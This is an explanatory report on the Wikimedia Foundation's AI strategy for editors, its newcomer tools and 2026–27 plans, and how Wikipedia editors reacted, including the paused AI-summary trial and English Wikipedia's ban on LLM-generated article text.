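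Neutral wording is worth practising. An October 2024 analysis, quoted in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Product Analytics* ticket for the task, found promotional words in 56% of newer volunteers' new-content edits on English Wikipedia. Editors reverted 22% of those edits, a rate 46.7% higher than for the rest.

The Foundation tried the task on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese editions from 31 March 2026. Newcomers completed it 38.7% more often than the usual copyediting task, with no drop in edit quality, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task*. The task became available to everyone on those editions in July. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that newcomers are more likely to finish the new task than the older one, not whether they go on to write neutrally in their own articles.

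Revise Tone belongs to an older series of small, guided tasks. In another of these tasks, Add a Link, an algorithm suggests words that could link to other articles, and the newcomer accepts or rejects each suggestion. On 3 September 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation extended Add a Link from 20% to 100% of eligible newcomers on English Wikipedia. Like much of the work since the strategy, this expanded an existing tool.

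### Newcomers who bring their own chatbot

Many newcomers use AI that the Foundation did not choose. Wiki Education is a separate US nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia. Its *Announcing the 2026–2027 Annual Plan* (2026) describes more students using AI to draft and revise coursework, and a real risk that they would put unverifiable text on Wikipedia. Wiki Education's staff spot-checked new editors' work, mainly to see whether the citations were real.

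*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* concluded in 2025 that editors should never paste a chatbot's output into an article. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* describes citations to real sources that do not contain the claim, a problem that is less obvious than invented sources and more troublesome. Reference Check can't catch this. If a student responds to its card with a chatbot's citation, the edit will count as a success in the trial figures unless someone reads the source and reverts the edit within 48 hours.

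Wiki Education uses a commercial detector, Pangram, to decide which work to examine. It found that text flagged by Pangram is very likely to fail a check against its sources, so a flag is useful even to someone who doesn't mind AI writing itself. Its training module for students suggests using chatbots to look for gaps in an article and to find sources, which leaves the reading and writing to the student.

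### What the 2026–27 plan adds

The Foundation's annual plan for July 2026 to June 2027 makes more specific promises to experienced moderators than the strategy did. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), a guide to the technical work, lists an automated system to detect and act against long-term abusers, people who keep returning after being blocked. The system should let moderators deal with these abusers' edits 20% faster. Datta writes "AI?" next to it, so the technology was apparently still uncertain in May 2026. Better automated signals of vandalism should also help administrators react to sprees of it 10% faster.

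The plan also combines the newcomer homepage and a page for moderators into a single personal dashboard. The Foundation had been preparing a trial of the moderators' page since 2025, for accounts with at least 100 edits. It will judge the combined dashboard by whether editors return within two weeks and edit again, which would show that people like the page but not that they patrol faster.

For newcomers, the plan funds more structured editing on phones, with suggestions inside the visual editor. Another project, Article Guidance, will guide people through writing a new article, and the Foundation will consider it a success if those articles are deleted less often than others. Better first drafts would save patrollers some work, but the deletion rate would not show whether the guidance also brings in more drafts than they can check.

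The Foundation has proposed improving one of its measures. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Increase constructive edits* set a 2025–26 target of raising the rate of constructive mobile edits by newer editors by 4%. Earlier successful tools had achieved about 3%. That rate can rise simply because discouraged newcomers abandon their edits, as some did when they saw Reference Check. For 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Set DE 1.1 (FY 26/27) impact target* proposes counting the newer registered editors who publish at least one constructive edit on a phone, so a tool that drives people away would score worse. The ticket did not yet give a target percentage.

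None of these measures covers the backlog of unchecked articles. The Foundation does not appear to have published the strategy's first yearly review, which was due around mid-2026.

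## How have editors and others in the movement responded?

The strategy drew little reaction in the editors' newspaper. The main argument over AI began a month later, when the Foundation announced a trial of AI-written summaries for readers. English Wikipedia's editors objected so strongly that the Foundation paused the trial two days later. Over the next nine months, the editors adopted rules on AI text stricter than anything in the strategy. Yet several editors who opposed the summaries said they would welcome AI that helped them find and fix problems, which is largely what the Foundation promised in the strategy.

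### A quiet May

The Signpost, a newspaper written by volunteers, ran no headline about the strategy in its issues of 1 May 2025, the day after the announcement, and 14 May. It had more urgent news about the Foundation to cover. A US federal prosecutor was threatening the Foundation's tax-exempt status, and its chief executive, Maryana Iskander, had announced that she would step down.

Editors were already paying attention to AI. The 1 May issue had a feature on its use on Russian Wikipedia. It also reported that English Wikipedia's editors had recently decided to discount comments in discussions that an LLM had obviously written, and to keep most wholly AI-generated images out of the encyclopedia. Editors could vote on these rules and apply them the next day. The strategy, a general plan with no named product, probably gave them less to argue about.

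Some editors were already uneasy about the Foundation's AI work. By early June they were debating whether English Wikipedia should adopt a formal position on it. The editor Berchanhimez had proposed a statement asking the Foundation to inform volunteers of new developments "early and often".

### Simple Article Summaries

On 2 June 2025 the Foundation's web team announced the trial on English Wikipedia's village pump, a set of pages where editors discuss the site. Much of Wikipedia is too hard for the average adult to read comfortably, and the team was trying to fix that. Volunteers write easier versions by hand in projects such as Simple English Wikipedia, but these projects exist in only a few languages.

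*Simple Article Summaries*, the project page on MediaWiki, describes a short machine-written summary that would sit at the top of an article, collapsed until the reader opened it. Its "unverified" label would change to "verified" once editors had a way to check summaries and had done so. The Foundation used Aya, Cohere's open-weight multilingual model. For two weeks in June, a small percentage of readers on the mobile site would be able to opt in.

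The Foundation had tested the idea twice. In October 2024, eight people tried a prototype, found it useful and had high trust in the summary. From 4 to 17 December, the Foundation showed summaries to people who had installed an experimental browser extension. The summaries appeared 10,198 times, and users opened them 825 times, or about 8%. Of the 101 answers to "Was this useful?", three-quarters were yes.

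These tests measured whether people liked the summaries but didn't check their accuracy. The planned trial had no target for accuracy either. Its targets were a click-through rate above 4% and no drop in how long people stayed or how many pages they viewed. High trust in unchecked summaries is also a mixed result, because readers who trust a summary have little reason to look for mistakes in it.

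Editors soon found errors in the Foundation's sample summary, which was about dopamine. On Wikipedia's *Village pump (technical)*, an editor signing as CMD compared it with the article it was supposed to simplify and found that the article supported only one of its five sentences. The summary said that dopamine creates a sense of pleasure, but the article called this a popular belief and said that pharmacologists now link dopamine to motivation instead.

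Another editor, Andrew Davidson, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarize the same article and thought the result matched the article's introduction. Others replied that one good result proved little, and one of them found two errors in a 162-word Gemini summary of the article on Genghis Khan. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so this objection is probably weaker now.

Some editors complained that Wikipedia articles already have summaries, an objection that better models would not resolve. The opening section, known as the lead, is meant to summarize the article, and editors often negotiate its wording at length. They have recorded dozens of agreements about the lead of the article on Donald Trump, some about single words. The editor Seraphimblade accused the Foundation of wanting to put "chatbot-generated junk above the actual leads". Levivich, who was much friendlier to AI,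 similarly argued that if a model could write a better opening paragraph, editors should use it as the opening paragraph.

Editors also worried about the work of checking the summaries, since several already spent much of their time removing AI-written drafts. English Wikipedia had just passed seven million articles. At one minute each, checking a summary for every article would take about 117,000 hours, and editors would have to repeat some of the work as articles changed. The Foundation planned nothing on that scale for June, but covering every article was the feature's logical end point. The summaries were for readers, so they fell outside the strategy, which the Foundation had narrowed to editors. But the strategy's objection to generating content faster than people can check it applied to them too.

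### The case for the experiment

A minority defended the trial or the thinking behind it. Femke, quoted in *Wikimedia Foundation's plans to introduce AI-generated article summaries to Wikipedia*, thought most technical articles were far too difficult, called this a key problem, and was glad that the Foundation was addressing it. She suspected that Wikipedia's quality reviews usually made these articles harder. But she had seen AI summaries elsewhere introduce false information, and she wanted editors to approve each summary before readers saw it.

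TheDJ was more alarmed by the reaction than by the summaries, and asked how Wikipedia could last for generations if it couldn't tolerate a two-week experiment. Sohom, who had urged the Foundation to reconsider, answered that experiments were fine but that this one felt like a deployment, and that readers would conclude Wikipedia was turning to AI just when its editors were discouraging people from using it. Seraphimblade thought a trial might be acceptable if readers could opt in. The project page described an opt-in trial, so a clearer announcement might have softened some of the opposition.

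Levivich suggested instead that the model write its own summary, compare it with the lead and list the differences on the article's discussion page, leaving editors to decide whether to change anything. He tried this with ChatGPT on an article about the 1880 Republican convention and got several reasonable suggestions within a minute. Novem Linguae doubted that this would save time, since judging AI suggestions can take as much thought as reading the sources and writing the text oneself. Their disagreement applies to much of the strategy, because a tool that produces suggestions helps only if editors can judge them quickly.

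The village pump may not represent editors as a whole. WhatamIdoing pointed out that only about one in 500 registered editors ever posts there, and only one in six even among more experienced accounts. Elsewhere on the page, Levivich warned that comments from people who choose to take part always give a skewed picture. Barkeep49 answered that the 85 people in this discussion were probably somewhat representative of those who would check the summaries. Both points seem right. The discussion was poor evidence of what all editors thought, let alone readers, but it gave good reason to expect that the Foundation would struggle to find volunteers to check the summaries.

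The Foundation was surveying randomly chosen editors at the same time, which could have given a more representative answer, but the survey's designers reversed the order of the positive and negative answers near the end. Several editors noticed the switch, and one said they had almost voted for the wrong side because of it. Researchers have since studied editors' views more formally. According to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, Heather Ford presented a paper in late 2025 on editors' concerns about generative AI.

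### The pause and the Foundation's promises

Olga Vasileva, the product manager for the summaries, announced the pause on the village pump on 4 June. Her colleague Marshall Miller, whom Neowin credited with the announcement, wrote in the discussion that night that the survey was still running and the team could turn it off the next day at the earliest.

The mobile trial had not begun by then, since Vasileva wrote that the team would "pause the launch of the experiment". Only the eight testers and the users of the browser extension in December 2024 had seen summaries. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* describes "an experiment that showed users AI-generated summaries", as if the trial had begun. *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025) dates the decision too late, placing it after 11 days of discussion.

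Vasileva said that younger generations were using the internet differently and that the Foundation was looking for ways to help them learn from Wikipedia. She conceded that it should have introduced the idea better and opened the discussion on the village pump in March. She also said that the Foundation had no plans to bring summaries to any edition without involving editors, and that editors would need a way to moderate any AI-summarized or adapted content.

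Many editors thanked her and then asked her to cancel the project. Under her commitments, the Foundation could involve editors and still overrule them. But the volunteers who maintain the site's styling could probably hide an unwanted box with a few lines of code. German Wikipedia's editors did much the same to an image viewer in 2014, and the Foundation responded with a new level of page protection that locked them out. In June 2025 Novem Linguae warned that hiding the summaries would be a major escalation, and the pause made hiding them unnecessary.

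The dispute changed how volunteers advise the Foundation. In a letter about its August board meeting, the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) reported that its Product and Technology Advisory Council had set up two working groups in July in response to English Wikipedia's reaction to AI. One advises the product teams on how to tell communities about new features, and the other on how to run experiments and explain them. The council began in October 2024 and is one of three pilots for sharing decisions with the wider movement.

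These groups address the complaint that editors heard about the trial too late. They do less for editors who object to AI-written text regardless of how the Foundation introduces it. Trust also depends on decisions unrelated to AI, such as the closure of Community Tech, the volunteers' wishlist team, in spring 2026.

### English Wikipedia's own rules

In 2023, English Wikipedia's editors considered a ban on AI too harsh because some of them found it useful. They became stricter as more machine-written drafts arrived. In an August 2025 discussion, one reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". That month the community extended speedy deletion, which lets an administrator remove a page without the usual debate, to pages that someone had apparently generated with an LLM and not reviewed.

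The clearest signs of AI text are sentences meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and references to works that don't exist. The rule therefore catches careless people more easily than careful ones. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer project to clean up AI text, called the rule a "band-aid". Less obvious cases still go through an ordinary deletion discussion, during which the article can stay up for a week.

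In March 2026 the community went further and prohibited editors from using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, except to copyedit their own writing or translate articles from other language editions. Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation* traces the ban partly to the argument over the summaries, which had shown that many editors opposed AI-generated content and that it was hard to write a rule that satisfied them without banning everything.

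The translation exception is slightly surprising, since editors had recently found faulty citations in AI translations. But editors had used machine translation for years, and a translator can at least check the result against the original article, which other volunteers wrote.

The ban and the strategy lead to similar results for now, but for different reasons. The strategy puts off investment in AI writing mainly because editors could not check all the new text. English Wikipedia's editors were also short of time, but their main objection was that LLM text often breaks the site's basic content rules, for example by making claims that the cited source does not support. If better tools let patrollers keep up, the strategy's reasoning might favour investing in AI writing. But the ban would remain until editors agreed to change it, and they would presumably want evidence that the text itself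 had improved.

The ban applies only to English Wikipedia, so the Foundation could still offer writing tools to editions that wanted them. But it would do so without its largest community and the editors with the most practice in spotting problems.

Enforcing the ban also causes problems. An interviewee in Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* noted that many volunteers treat em dashes as a sign of AI, although Wikipedia's own style calls for them. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years complains of "extreme AI-purity policies" on the English and German editions. The editor reports being falsely accused of adding AI text to an article and complaining without success to both English Wikipedia's arbitration committee and the Foundation. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but false accusations are likely wherever people judge authorship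 by style. LLM Paste Check avoids some of this problem by looking for hidden traces of a chatbot instead.

### How much AI the movement wants

Few people in the movement reject AI entirely. The same interviewee described editors as "certainly not against AI", since they have long relied on it to detect vandalism. Jimmy Wales holds a fairly typical position. He opposes letting AI edit articles directly, but in 2025 he suggested using it to point out inconsistencies and missing information, to give feedback on rejected drafts and to summarize long discussions for editors who join late.

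At Wikimania 2026 he said the flood of poor AI text was one of the movement's three main challenges, but that editors should not let their anger about it blind them to good uses of AI. He expected some volunteers to start running AI bots with their community's approval, as others have long done with simpler bots. This may conflict with keeping AI out of editing, depending on what the bots do.

Netha Hussain, a physician who edits medical articles, told the same audience that generative AI had freed up a lot of the time she used to spend on infoboxes and categories, so she can now write. But AI answers also keep people away from Wikipedia, which leaves her fewer colleagues to ask about a citation. The strategy aims to give editors more time for discussion, but her experience suggests that they could have fewer people to discuss things with. She also finds that chatbots' translations into Malayalam,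 her mother tongue, are sometimes so bad that they are useless. Wales agreed that this was a problem but thought that translation into smaller languages had improved dramatically.

Others worry more about stagnation. Richard Knipel, the volunteer who drafted an article with ChatGPT in 2022, and Andrew Lih, another veteran, feared as early as 2023 that Wikipedia was becoming less bold and starting to resist change reflexively. After the summaries dispute, critics could point out that editors had stopped a small, optional and clearly labelled trial before it produced any data. Younger readers who are used to short videos may not read long articles, and the Foundation still doesn't know whether summaries would help them.

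Some of the movement's organisations want a larger role in AI than the strategy describes. In November 2025 Wikimedia CH, the Swiss chapter, brought together 20 Wikimedians, AI developers, researchers and journalists in Lausanne. The organisers' main thesis, according to Open Future's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* (2026), was that Wikimedia should become the backbone of a public knowledge infrastructure governed by people. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) developed that idea in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper for the chapter. They favour a coordinated response from the movement and see the AI summit planned for Geneva in 2027 as an opportunity. Such a response would mean influencing how the rest of the world builds AI, whereas the Foundation's strategy concentrates on giving editors better tools.

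At Wikimania, Valdelli argued for coordination instead of a single strategy. He thought different groups should try different approaches, because the whole movement would lose time if it committed to a wrong one. Chris Albon, who co-wrote the Foundation's three-year strategy, largely agreed. When asked what the movement should stop investing in, he said large multi-year bets, because even people inside the leading AI companies could not predict the next six months. He recommended many small experiments, including some that would fail. This criticism applies less to his own strategy than to most long plans, because it names no products and provides for a review every year.
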